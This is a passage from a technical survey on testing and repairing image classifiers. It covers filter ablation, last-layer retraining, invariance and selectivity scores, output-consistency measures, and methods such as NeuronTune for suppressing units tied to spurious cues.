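Chen and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight, and a filter contains many weights, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier work on units. They also note that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. Their results suggest caution about ranking filters by weight size alone, although Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's total weight predicted its importance fairly well.

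### Why ablation can mislead

Ablating one filter may have no visible effect if others do the same job. Suppose the boat network had six identical water units with a weight of 0.5 each, instead of one with a weight of 3. Its margins would be the same. Fixing one unit at its mean would move each margin by only 0.25 and change no answers, so an accuracy test would suggest that the network didn't need that unit. The tester would have to fix three of them before the network got the boat on land and the car by water right.

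In the penultimate layer, the tester can measure the network's full dependence on a cue by adding up the contributions of all units that respond to it. In earlier layers the contributions don't simply add up, so the tester has to ablate groups of filters. Zhou and colleagues did this by repeatedly removing whichever unit's loss most reduced accuracy on a class. Removing five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

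Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, distinguish how closely a filter's activation follows the network's margin for the correct class from how easily the remaining filters in the layer could replace it. An importance score can mix up these two properties. They estimate replaceability from how strongly the filter responds to variation in its input and how much it overlaps with the other filters.

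Safaai and colleagues found that, in three kinds of CNN trained on CIFAR-100, how strongly a filter responded was almost unrelated to its relevance to the task, with an average correlation of 0.012. The measures of replaceability predicted which filters the network could do without better than the measures of relevance did. In VGG-16, one of the three architectures, weight size was the best single predictor. Early filters tended to have near-duplicates, while in deeper layers it took a group of filters to replace one. Looking for a single near-duplicate of a suspicious deep filter may therefore miss the redundancy.

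Networks may also compensate for an ablated filter. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes such self-repair in language models. A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the intact network wasn't using the filter.

The opposite error comes from giving a filter an output it never produced in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. A filter that is active in every training image never output zero in training, so zeroing it may disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to its cue.

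Morcos and colleagues found that fixing filters at their mean damaged their CIFAR-10 networks significantly more than fixing them at zero. One possible reason is that a filter for something rare outputs zero on most images, so later layers often receive zero from it but rarely receive a weak response spread over the whole map. A histogram of the filter's normal activations would show whether zero or the mean is more typical.

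*The Hydra Effect* favours resampling, in which the replacement activation comes from another real input. The edited pictures described earlier suit this well. The tester runs the network on a picture of a boat on land, copies only the water filter's feature map, and inserts it while the network processes the same boat on water. In the invented network, this changes the margin from 2.5 to −0.5, so the network no longer classifies the picture as a boat, even though the hull unit is still active.

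### Retraining only the last layer

A network that depends on the background may still have filters that respond to the object. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds and measuring its accuracy on the group it handled worst. They also tested it on birds against plain grey:

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
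|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised the birds well on grey. Its filters had learned to detect the bird, but on normal test images the background often influenced its decisions more. The network in the last row was trained only on grey, so it can't have learned to use land and water as cues. Its accuracy on the worst group was still only 75.2% on normal backgrounds. This limits what the test can show, because unfamiliar surroundings can lower accuracy without any spurious cue.

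Kirichenko and colleagues then kept all the filters of a normally trained network, discarded its output weights, and fitted new ones on validation images drawn equally from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful cue when it matches the class 95% of the time. In the boat network, the same procedure would reduce the water unit's weight to about zero, so the decision would depend on the hull and wheel units.

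Retraining only the output weights complements ablation, which tests what the network currently uses. If the new weights restore accuracy, the penultimate layer already contains usable object features, and the errors came largely from how the old weights combined them.

The Waterbirds networks had first trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned their bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, the networks could, with new output weights, identify the harder object almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always predicted the label, this still worked well for harder digits and for clothes, but not for cars and trucks.

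Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why the method works. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images in both the original training set and the retraining set. Retraining improved results significantly only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original set. Worst-group accuracy was then similar to that of a network trained with the better balance from the start. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' main claim, because it suggests filters trained on biased images were about as useful as filters trained on balanced ones. But it also means the test needs images in which the cue and the label conflict.

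*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such images can be scarce. A balanced set taken from the Waterbirds training images could have only 56 per group, or 224 in all, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units to reweight. Success on Waterbirds also may not carry over to other data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve performance on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious cues.

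*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) gives one reason for this. After global average pooling, a single unit may combine core and spurious features. If a unit responds equally to hulls and to water, changing its output weight can't keep one and suppress the other. The hull and the water may still appear in different places in the feature maps before pooling, so a failed retraining doesn't prove that the network has no usable object features.

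## How well filter scores predict accuracy in new conditions

Invariance is usually measured to find out whether a network will perform well in conditions missing from its training. Madan and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues each measured filter scores and accuracy in the same networks. In all three studies, higher invariance went with higher accuracy on pairings of object and condition left out of training. Networks often did well on pairings included in training even when they had little invariance.

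### Held-out views of cars and toys

Madan and colleagues trained their CNNs from random starting weights to name both the object and the viewpoint. They report the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so a network that gets 90% of the objects and 40% of the views right scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. With the number of images fixed, networks trained on more cells of the combinations grid scored substantially higher on the held-out cells. Object accuracy alone did not always rise so steadily, which they attribute to the random choice of cells.

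Accuracy on new images of the training pairings fell somewhat as the number of those pairings rose. Networks trained on more pairings had fewer images of each and had to handle more varied images of every object. They also faced a broader test, because the test images came from the same pairings as their training data. A developer who chose between these networks by validation accuracy would therefore tend to pick one trained on few pairings, and those networks do worst on new pairings.

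Architecture has a similar effect. A shared network uses one set of convolutional layers for both tasks, while separate networks learn one task each. Shared networks did as well as separate ones or slightly better on pairings from training, but separate networks did much better on held-out pairings. This held for five CNN designs, and networks that shared only some layers fell in between. Size doesn't explain the result, because a pair of separate networks with one-eighth as many neurons as an enlarged shared network still did much better.

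The filter scores followed the same pattern. In the last convolutional layer, the median combined score rose with data diversity and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. The differences were much clearer in invariance than in selectivity. Madan and colleagues suggest that a network with only one task can discard information about the other, so its filters can specialise more easily.

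They describe their evidence as correlational. Greater data diversity also makes the view a weaker cue to the object, so accuracy might improve through changes to the output weights alone, regardless of how the filters change. Comparing separate with shared networks partly avoids this problem because both train on the same images, but the networks differ in more than their filter scores. A stronger test would be to raise invariance directly and measure whether accuracy also rises, as Sakai and colleagues tried to do with the training methods in the next section.

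It is also hard to call these scores predictions, because they are computed from a grid that covers every pairing, including the held-out ones. For example, a filter that gives 0.9 for a car in four training views and 0.2 in the held-out view has an invariance of 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3 over all five views, but 1 over the four training views. The low score comes entirely from the held-out images, on which the network is about to fail. Anyone who has those images and their labels can measure the network's accuracy on them directly. The filter score is therefore useful for explaining a failure, but not for predicting it.

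### New orientations of familiar objects

Cooper and colleagues offer a way around this difficulty. They trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 aeroplanes, so chance accuracy was 2%. The training images showed between 10 and 40 of the objects from every orientation and the rest only from a narrow range, for example with the nose pointing down. Every network trained on 200,000 images, 4,000 of each object. The study first appeared in 2021. A later version, which cites work from 2025, covers ResNet-18, two other networks with convolutional layers (one of them also recurrent) and a vision transformer.

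The more objects a network had seen from all sides, the better it recognised the other objects in new orientations, but only in certain ones. Networks could recognise objects turned slightly away from the training views, and objects rotated in-plane, which turns the picture without changing which parts of the object are visible. They could sometimes also recognise views with a familiar silhouette. For example, an aeroplane seen only from the front in training was also recognisable from behind. In the remaining orientations, average accuracy was at chance or below.

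To describe this pattern, Cooper and colleagues built a model from the geometry of the rotations. Any two orientations are linked by a single turn through some angle φ about some axis. For each new orientation, they calculate two values:

nearness = 1 − φ / 180°

in-plane value = |cos(angle between the axis and the camera's line of sight)|

The model compares the new orientation with every training orientation on two values, nearness and in-plane rotation, and keeps the highest of each. A turn of 45° has a nearness of 0.75. The in-plane value is 1 if the axis of rotation points at the camera, because the picture only rotates, and 0 if the object turns as it would on a turntable in front of the camera. The model calculates the same two values for orientations that share a silhouette with a training view. It then passes all four values through S-shaped curves and adds up the results.

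With 40 objects seen from all sides, the model's output had a correlation above 0.8 with the network's accuracy across orientations for aeroplanes, cars and abstract block shapes. Cooper and colleagues chose the 12 adjustable numbers in the model's S-shaped curves to maximise this correlation, so 0.8 measures how well the model fits existing results. Its predictions for an untested network might be less accurate. As the number of fully seen objects grew, the in-plane value became a better predictor and nearness a worse one, so the extra objects mainly helped with in-plane rotations.

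The researchers then compared each filter's response in the training orientations with its response in the new ones. Across experiments, accuracy on the partly seen objects rose with invariance. Invariance was also clearly higher for the orientations the model marked as easy than for the others. The vision transformer showed the same trend, but its invariance scores were all higher. The same score may therefore indicate good generalisation in a CNN but poor generalisation in a transformer, so scores are best compared within one architecture.

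The study's results for fully seen objects are the most useful for judging whether filter scores predict accuracy. The networks recognised these objects almost perfectly in every orientation, however invariant the filters were. Yet the filters were still more invariant for them in the easy orientations than in the hard ones, as they were for the partly seen objects. In most experiments, the invariance scores for the two groups of objects differed by less than about 0.1.

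A tester could use this. Suppose a network has seen 40 aeroplanes from all sides and ten only from the front, and the only available test images show the 40. Accuracy on the 40 is close to 100% from every view, so it doesn't help the tester predict which views of the other ten will cause trouble. Low invariance on the 40 in a particular range of views is a hint that the network will have trouble with the other ten in that range. Cooper and colleagues didn't test this procedure, but their results suggest it could work.

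The researchers attribute this to filters that respond to parts shared by several objects. If a filter has learned to detect a tail fin in many orientations on 40 aeroplanes, it will also detect the fin on the 41st, even though the network saw that one only from the front during training. Accuracy in new orientations also improved when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the partly seen ones were block shapes. It is less clear why the benefit is mostly limited to in-plane rotations, but the researchers suspect that other rotations are harder because parts of the object hide one another.

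### Recognition without invariant filters

Jang and colleagues provide the main evidence against the idea that robustness requires invariance. They trained AlexNet on the faces of 388 people and ResNet-18 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For some categories, they transformed half the images shown in training, for example by blurring them or adding noise. All the other training images were normal. The blur and noise were strong enough that a face network trained without them classified fewer than 10% of the altered images correctly.

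The researchers varied how many categories had transformed images in the training set, then tested each network on transformed images of both those categories and the rest. When only a few categories had them, the network recognised new transformed images of those categories very well, with accuracy near 100% when there was about one such category. But the units in the penultimate layer had almost no invariance, and the network did badly on transformed images of all the other categories.

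Such a network appears to use the transformation as a spurious cue to the class. For example, if only one person in the training set is ever blurred, the network can learn to label any blurred face as that person. The network mostly misclassified transformed images from the other categories as categories it had seen transformed, which supports this interpretation.

A small invented network shows how this works. Training includes sharp and blurred photographs of Anna but only sharp ones of Ben. Anna's score is the sum of the first and third units, and Ben's score is the second unit:

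| Unit | Anna, sharp | Anna, blurred | Ben, sharp | Ben, blurred (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's face | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's face | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blur | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network's answer | Anna | Anna | Ben | Anna |

The network gets all three training pairings right, although every unit has an invariance of 0. It fails only on blurred photographs of Ben.

As Jang and colleagues transformed more categories in training, the transformation became a weaker clue to an image's category, and accuracy on those categories fell. Accuracy on transformed images of the other categories rose, and so did invariance. Across their networks, invariance was correlated with accuracy on the categories they had shown only in normal form during training, and this held for every transformation tested. Invariance had no consistent relationship with accuracy on the categories they had transformed in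 training.

The size of the effect depended on the transformation. With colour changes, training on a few transformed categories was enough for high accuracy on the rest, probably because ordinary photographs already vary in colour. The benefit of training on blurred or similarly filtered images also carried over well as the number of transformed categories grew. For rotations of 90° and 180°, accuracy on the other categories improved by only a few percentage points, even when training included nearly all categories in rotated form. The similarity of the categories may also matter, since invariance to blur spread more readily between faces than between the very different classes of ImageNet.

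In networks trained on rotated faces, some units preferred rotated images, others preferred upright ones, and many were in between. Jang and colleagues suggest that this specialisation partly explains how the networks recognised rotated faces without invariance, but they consider the mechanism unresolved. They found the same overall pattern in a third architecture, Inception, although it had more invariant units than AlexNet.

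These results are compatible with those of the other two groups, whose new pairings also combined a familiar object with a condition that had appeared in training only with other objects. Low invariance is therefore a warning sign only if the network will have to handle such pairings. A network that only inspects the same 20 machine parts from the same three angles can work well with a separate filter for each combination of part and angle.

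High invariance doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. If a filter's response falls from 1.0 to 0.9, its invariance by Jang and colleagues' formula is 0.95. But if that filter has a weight of 1 in the correct class's score, the score drops by 0.1, which changes the answer if that class was ahead by only 0.05.

How much invariance a network should have also depends on its task. *CEM500K, a large-scale heterogeneous unlabeled cellular electron microscopy image dataset* (2021) reported that virtually all the neurons of a network trained on electron-microscope images of cells were invariant to rotation, compared with about 70% in a network trained on ImageNet. A slice of a cell has no right way up. Most photographs do, and orientation can help to identify an object in them, so the lower figure is not a defect in a network for photographs.

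None of the three groups thoroughly tested the hardest case, a condition absent from the training data for every object. Madan and colleagues came closest, training networks on cars seen from front to side and testing them on views from side to back. Accuracy again improved with more diverse data and with separate networks. Jang and colleagues leave open what happens when a transformation falls outside the range used in training, or when several occur together.

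### Checking the answers instead of the filters

If the purpose is only to predict accuracy, a tester may not need to look inside the network at all. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared a network's answer for each image with its answer for a rotated or greyscale copy. Let p be the network's probability for its chosen class on the original and q the same for the copy. They define effective invariance as:

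EI = √(p × q) if the network chooses the same class both times, and 0 otherwise

If a network's two predictions for an image are both "cow", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If the prediction changes from "cow" to "horse", it scores 0. The network's overall score is the average over all test images, and calculating it requires no labels.

Deng and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet models, including CNNs and vision transformers, on eight test sets that ranged from ordinary photographs to sketches and paintings. On four of the sets, effective invariance to rotation had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.93 with accuracy on a logit scale. For invariance to greyscale conversion, the correlations on three test sets were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.94. The highest was for paintings and other artistic images, where colours are often unusual.

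The relationship also held for a single network across test sets. For each of six networks, the correlation between effective invariance and accuracy was above 0.9 across different corrupted versions of ImageNet. Someone with unlabelled images from several new locations could therefore use the score to guess where a network will do worst.

Including confidence is important. A common alternative, Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the full list of class probabilities changes. Lower divergence means more consistency, so a good predictor would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The correlation was −0.86 on ordinary ImageNet images, but ranged from −0.30 to 0.13 on three harder test sets. A network with low confidence spreads its probabilities over many classes, so the lists for the original and the copy are similar even when the top answer changes. Average confidence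 alone and agreement between the two answers without confidence were also weaker predictors on these harder sets.

A high correlation across 150 models is less helpful for choosing between two similar ones. On two very hard test sets, 83 of the models had accuracies below 20%. The overall correlation was still above 0.88, but most of the models trained only on ImageNet were scattered at the bottom in no clear order. The trend came mainly from models trained on more data. More training data may also raise consistency and accuracy separately, just as more diverse data may raise both filter scores and accuracy.

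Training a network for consistency can also disturb the relationship. Deng and colleagues looked at 14 versions of ResNet-50 trained with various kinds of artificially altered images. These followed the usual trend on two test sets but not on a third, made up of photographs chosen because an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Three versions trained on more real data followed the trend on all three test sets. The researchers also warn that the relationship may differ for networks with rotation invariance built into their architecture.

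A more basic weakness is that rotating or greying the whole picture leaves most spurious cues in place. Suppose a network identifies cows by grass. It labels a camel on grass "cow" with a probability of 0.9, and does the same for an upside-down copy. Its effective invariance is 0.9, although both answers are wrong. A copy with a different background would expose the problem, and the same formula would apply. As with filter scores, the tester has to choose a change that separates the object from the suspected cue.

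The measures differ in what the tester must have:

| Measure | Images | Labels | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the new condition | New condition | Category | No |
| Selectivity and invariance from the grid | All pairings | Category and condition | Yes |
| Pairwise filter invariance | Originals and altered copies | Only to set the threshold | Yes |
| Effective invariance | Originals and altered copies | None | No |

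Effective invariance is more practical for ranking networks. Deng and colleagues tested it on far more networks than the three filter studies covered, but they compared it only with other measures of a network's output, so their study doesn't show whether filter scores would have predicted accuracy better. Filter scores also help locate a fault, which an output score can't do. If a network's answer changes when a car turns sideways, effective invariance records the failure but doesn't show whether a car filter stopped responding or a background filter gained more influence over the answer.

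Much of this work predates the vision models now in common use. *Empirical Evaluation of Invariances in Deep Vision Models* (2025) still says it is poorly understood how CNNs and vision transformers achieve invariance.

### A contest to predict generalisation

A 2020 contest compared measures taken inside networks with measures of their output, although on an easier problem. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) gave entrants' programs trained CNNs and their training data. The programs had to rank the networks by the gap between training and test accuracy. Nearly all the networks were close to perfect on their training images, but even networks with the same architecture could differ by as much as 20 points in test accuracy.

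If deep networks generalised better than shallow ones, a measure that only reflected depth could look informative. To make it hard to win by exploiting such obvious differences, the organisers also grouped networks with the same settings and checked whether a measure still helped to order the networks within each group. A score of 0 means the measure carried no information, and higher scores are better.

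The runner-up used only the network's outputs. In *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) flipped, cropped, brightened or otherwise altered the training images and gave each network penalty points when its answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the penalty was the change in its probability. Of the three submissions they describe, the best scored 41.8 on the public networks but only 10.6 on the private ones that decided the contest. They set the penalty sizes by experiment, so the penalties may have been overfitted to the public networks.

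The winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, multiplied two measures together. One of them, the Davies–Bouldin index, resembles selectivity and invariance calculated for a whole layer. For two classes it is:

(spread of class 1 + spread of class 2) / distance between the class centres

If the activations for cars and buses each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the index is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Invariant filters should lower the index because they respond similarly to images of the same class, and selective filters should lower it because they move the classes further apart. The winners' general-purpose version used the first layer because this made different architectures easier to compare. That is surprising if the index works by detecting invariance to pose, which usually develops in later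 layers.

The other measure tests the network's answers by averaging two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and counting how often the network misclassifies the blend. Natekar and Sharma preferred blends to flips and colour changes because a tester may not know which alterations the network trained on. A network trained on flipped images will handle flips well even if it has other weaknesses.

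They also report scores for a different measure, the margin on blended images. This estimates how far a blend is from the point where the network would change its answer. The last four rows decided the contest:

| Networks trained on | Clustering × errors on blends (winner) | Margin on blends |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| House numbers | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 31.79 | 43.22 |
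| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| Flowers | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| Pets | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| Clothes | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, with flips and crops | 25.86 | 20.78 |

The winning measure averages 22.9 over the last four rows, against 13.9 for the margin. Most of that lead comes from the flowers; without them, the averages are 15.9 and 14.7. The margin does better in five of the eight rows overall. On the house numbers, clustering alone scored 7.98, errors on blends scored 22.75 and their product scored 32.05, so the internal measure seems to have improved the score there. On the first CIFAR-10 set, the product scored zero.

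The contest gives some support for combining internal measures with output measures, but no single measure was reliable across datasets. Its test images came from the same source as the training images, so a small gap between training and test accuracy is evidence against memorisation but not against reliance on a spurious cue.

### Keeping the condition instead of discarding it

Filter scores may also underrate networks that keep information about the condition but store it so that it doesn't interfere with the category. Researchers call such a representation factorised. Here is an invented layer with two units:

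| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car facing left | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Car facing right | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Bus facing left | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bus facing right | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither unit can identify a car by itself. Unit 1, for example, gives 2 both for a car facing right and for a bus facing left. But the sum of the two units is 6 for a car and 2 for a bus, whichever way they face. The difference between the units gives the direction, since unit 1 is 2 higher than unit 2 for vehicles facing left and 2 lower for vehicles facing right.

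After activations are divided by the highest value, each unit has an invariance of only 0.5 and is equally selective for direction and category. Madan and colleagues' rule would count both as viewpoint units, so a tester would conclude that the layer had no category units. Yet the layer contains all the information needed to recognise cars and buses in both directions.

The layer can also handle a new pairing. Suppose training leaves out the bus facing right. A network that adds the two units and answers "car" when the sum is above 4 classifies the three training pairings and the missing one correctly. A network that uses unit 2 alone, with a threshold of 1, also gets the training pairings right but calls the new bus a car. A penalty on large weights would favour the sum, which separates the classes equally well with smaller weights. A factorised layer therefore allows the network to generalise,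 but whether it does depends on the output weights.

One way to test for this is to record how each unit's activation changes when the object turns, multiply each change by the unit's weight and add up the results. As in the boat network, the weight here is the difference between the unit's weights for the two classes. When the car turns from left to right, unit 1 falls by 2 and unit 2 rises by 2. With equal weights the total is zero, so the turn doesn't affect the class score. A small total alongside large changes in individual units is a sign that the network handles the condition through a combination of units.

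Real networks retain information about conditions while recognising objects. Pooling, for instance, helped Madan and colleagues' network recognise digits in new positions without harming its ability to report where they were. Cooper and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that keeps similar images close together, to plot each image's 512 activations in a network's penultimate layer as a point on a flat map. Most objects formed their own clusters. Within each cluster, the orientations were arranged in a smooth progression from those the network handled well to those it didn't.

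This ordering is compatible with a factorised representation but doesn't prove there is one. In a factorised layer, turning any object would change the activations in roughly the same way and preserve the differences between objects. The map can't show whether this happens, because t-SNE distorts distances and directions.

Shared networks, which had to preserve the viewpoint in the same layers as the category, did much worse on new pairings than separate networks. This suggests that keeping both kinds of information often makes networks generalise less well to new pairings. The shared layers may have been poorly factorised, or the output weights may not have made good use of them. The scores of individual filters can't show which explanation is right, and Madan and colleagues acknowledge that networks may generalise in ways that such scores don't capture.

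## Training and repairing networks whose filters fail the test

A network that fails to recognise cars from the side may have seen too few side views in training, or it may have learned to associate side views with buses. Its errors help distinguish these causes. If it labels most of these cars as buses, and buses were the only vehicles shown from the side in training, it is probably using the side view as a spurious cue. If its errors are spread across many categories, a lack of side views is the more likely explanation.

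Photographs of the missing pairings help both when a network has seen too few conditions and when it uses a spurious cue. If nobody can collect them, the first fault calls for training that makes the filters carry over to new pairings, and the second for training that stops the network using the cue. Wrong labels need a different remedy. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, removed the neurons most sensitive to corrupted examples and fine-tuned the network on the cleaner ones. On CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels, this gained about 10 points over ordinary retraining.

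### Training for conditions that are missing

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022), in *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, tested three changes to the training of a ResNet-18. Besides their rendered cars and spotlit household goods, they used toy vehicles from iLab-2M and handwritten digits in different positions. Within each dataset, the number of training images stayed the same at all three levels of data diversity:

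| Dataset | Grid | Training images | Share of cells in training (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Positions | 9 digits, 9 positions | 54,000 | 2/9, 4/9, 8/9 |
| iLab-Orientations | 6 vehicles, 6 views | 18,000 | 2/6, 3/6, 5/6 |
| CarsCG-Orientations | 10 cars, 10 views | 3,400 | 2/10, 5/10, 9/10 |
| MiscGoods-Illuminations | 5 objects, 5 lighting conditions | 800 | 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 |

With ordinary training, accuracy on the training pairings was above 80% in nearly every case. On the other pairings it was 20 to 70 points lower at low diversity and 10 to 50 points lower at medium diversity. Even at high diversity, the gap for the rendered cars and the household goods was more than 10 points.

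The simplest change is to train for longer. Developers often stop once validation accuracy levels off, partly to avoid overfitting. In Sakai and colleagues' experiments, it levelled off within 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They continued to 1,000 epochs, which took about a week, and in many cases accuracy on new pairings kept rising slowly long after validation accuracy had stopped. They call this longer training late stopping.

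Another change concerns batch normalisation, a step that keeps a layer's inputs on a steady scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. During training, the mean comes from the current batch of images. For later use, the network keeps a moving average:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the current batch

The momentum β determines how long old batches affect the average. At 0.99, the default in TensorFlow, the latest 100 batches make up 63% of the average, while at 0.9 the latest ten make up 65%. Sakai and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 0.99 and found the default too high in almost every case. On the rendered cars, tuning β raised accuracy on new pairings and made it vary less between epochs. One possible reason is that a long average includes batches processed with earlier versions of the weights. In standard implementations β doesn't affect the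 weights, so a developer can try other values just by recomputing the averages.

The remaining change acts on the activations directly. It adds a penalty, the invariance loss, to the usual classification loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × distance between the activations for two images of the same category

The distance covers all 512 units in the last ReLU layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the layer had only two of the invented car filters, A (robust) and B (front views only). A car seen from the front gives activations of 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, and a car seen from the side gives 0.8 and 0.1. The distance is √(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.91, and nearly all of it comes from B. Training can reduce it by making B respond to side views, which would be a real improvement, or by silencing B.

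Both images in a pair come from the training set, so the penalty can only compare conditions in which their category appeared during training. At low diversity, there are only two such conditions per category. Any invariance to the other conditions has to carry over from objects that did appear in them during training.

Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann, in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, had earlier used a loss that compares altered copies of the same picture, so it needs no labels. They divide the average distance between copies by the average distance between all images in the batch, so the network cannot lower the loss just by shrinking its activations. Halving every activation in a layer and doubling the output weights would not change this ratio or the network's answers, but it would halve the distance in Sakai and colleagues' loss.

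A nine-layer CNN trained with this loss became more invariant in every layer except the last, and training took about 10% longer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2%, compared with 91.5% without the loss. The small gain is unsurprising, because Hernández-García and colleagues tested the network only on images like those it was trained on, and networks can do well on such images with little invariance.

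### How much the three changes helped

The largest gain on new pairings was 22.2 points, from late stopping at high data diversity. Late stopping and the invariance loss were each the best method for some combinations of dataset and diversity, while tuning batch normalisation never was. The gains were relatively small on the toy vehicles.

The methods interfere with one another. Networks trained with all three together did worse than ordinarily trained networks in 7 of 12 comparisons. Training a separate network with each method and keeping the one that did best on a validation set did better than ordinary training in 11 of 12.

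Sakai and colleagues chose the settings for each method by accuracy on new pairings in a reserved trial, then ran five other trials for the results. This keeps lucky results from the reserved trial out of the averages, but a developer who has no images of new pairings can't choose settings this way. The search was also wider for some methods than others, with five learning rates for ordinary training and 100 combinations of settings for the invariance loss. The researchers report that the results were not very sensitive to these choices.

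The three methods also outperformed PGI and CMMD, two existing methods that make a network respond similarly to images with and without a suspected spurious cue. This approach makes sense when the cue is grass behind cows, but a network trained without side views may have no such cue to remove. Combining PGI or CMMD with the new methods substantially improved their accuracy.

To see whether the filters had changed, Sakai and colleagues computed the combined score for selectivity and invariance and summarised each layer by its upper 20th percentile. Across all datasets, levels of diversity and methods, this score had a correlation of 0.891 with accuracy on new pairings. Data diversity raises both, however, so the correlation could be high even if the three methods had no consistent effect on the filters. Comparing each method with ordinary training on the same data removes this problem:

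| | Accuracy rose | Accuracy did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Filter score rose (26 cases) | 23 | 3 |
| Filter score did not rise (10 cases) | 6 | 4 |

Accuracy rose in 88% of the cases where the score rose and in 60% of the others. If score and accuracy were unrelated, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 8% of the time. The 36 cases also share 12 baselines, so they are not independent. The table therefore supports a link between filter scores and accuracy, but much less firmly than the correlation suggests.

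### Suppressing units that go with mistakes

Refitting the output weights on balanced images often helps a network that uses a spurious cue, but balancing the images requires labels for the cue. NeuronTune, the method of Zheng and colleagues, instead uses their unit score (the median activation on a class's mistakes minus the median on its correct answers). If a unit's score is positive for any class, NeuronTune sets the unit to zero for every class. It then refits the output weights on the training images, drawing equal numbers from each class.

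In the invented boat network, NeuronTune would remove only the water unit, because no other unit has a positive score. Refitting also resets the constant, so the network no longer classifies every picture as a car, as it did when the water unit was zeroed without refitting. The hull and wheel units can then separate boats from cars on any background.

The process can run several times. To choose among the resulting networks without labels for the cue, Zheng and colleagues sum the absolute values of all the scores and keep the network with the highest total. They associate a low total with memorisation.

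They derive the unit score from a simplified linear model. Each image has a core part, which determines the label apart from some noise, and a spurious part, which agrees with the label with probability p and is reversed otherwise. Suppose that a unit typically gives c + s when the cue agrees with the label and c − s when it conflicts. If p is above 3/4 and the cue is much less noisy than the core part, most correct answers come from agreeing images and most mistakes from conflicting ones. The score is then about

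(c − s) − (c + s) = −2s

A positive score therefore means s is negative, so the unit responds more strongly when the cue conflicts with the label. For waterbirds, such a unit would respond to land.

The same model predicts that the repair will help but will not make the network independent of the cue. Suppose p is 0.95 and the core part has nine times the noise variance of the cue. Ordinary training then gives the cue a weight of 0.81 and the core part 0.19, whereas training on unbiased data would give them weights of 0 and 1. If every unit responds about equally to both parts, NeuronTune raises the core weight to about 0.81 but leaves the cue's weight unchanged. On a typical conflicting image, the balance moves from 0.19 − 0.81 = −0.62, a wrong answer, to 0, a tie.

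The benchmark results are better than a tie. These are accuracies for the worst group in Waterbirds and in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the person's gender is the spurious cue:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Output weights refitted with balanced classes, no suppression | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| NeuronTune, refitted on half the validation images | 92.5% | 87.3% |

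Suppression accounted for roughly half of the gain on Waterbirds and most of it on CelebA. On CivilComments, a text dataset, refitting with balanced classes accounted for 24.1 of the 25.0 points gained. Last-layer retraining, which uses labels for the cue, reached 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA, so NeuronTune did about as well without those labels. Average accuracy fell by about 3 points on Waterbirds and by 4 to 5 on CelebA.

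The method's results depend heavily on which images are used to find the units. When Zheng and colleagues scored units on the training images instead of the validation images, worst-group accuracy was only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. They suggest that the network may already have memorised patterns in its training images. The method compares right answers with wrong ones, so it needs images the network was not trained on, including enough where the cue conflicts with the label.

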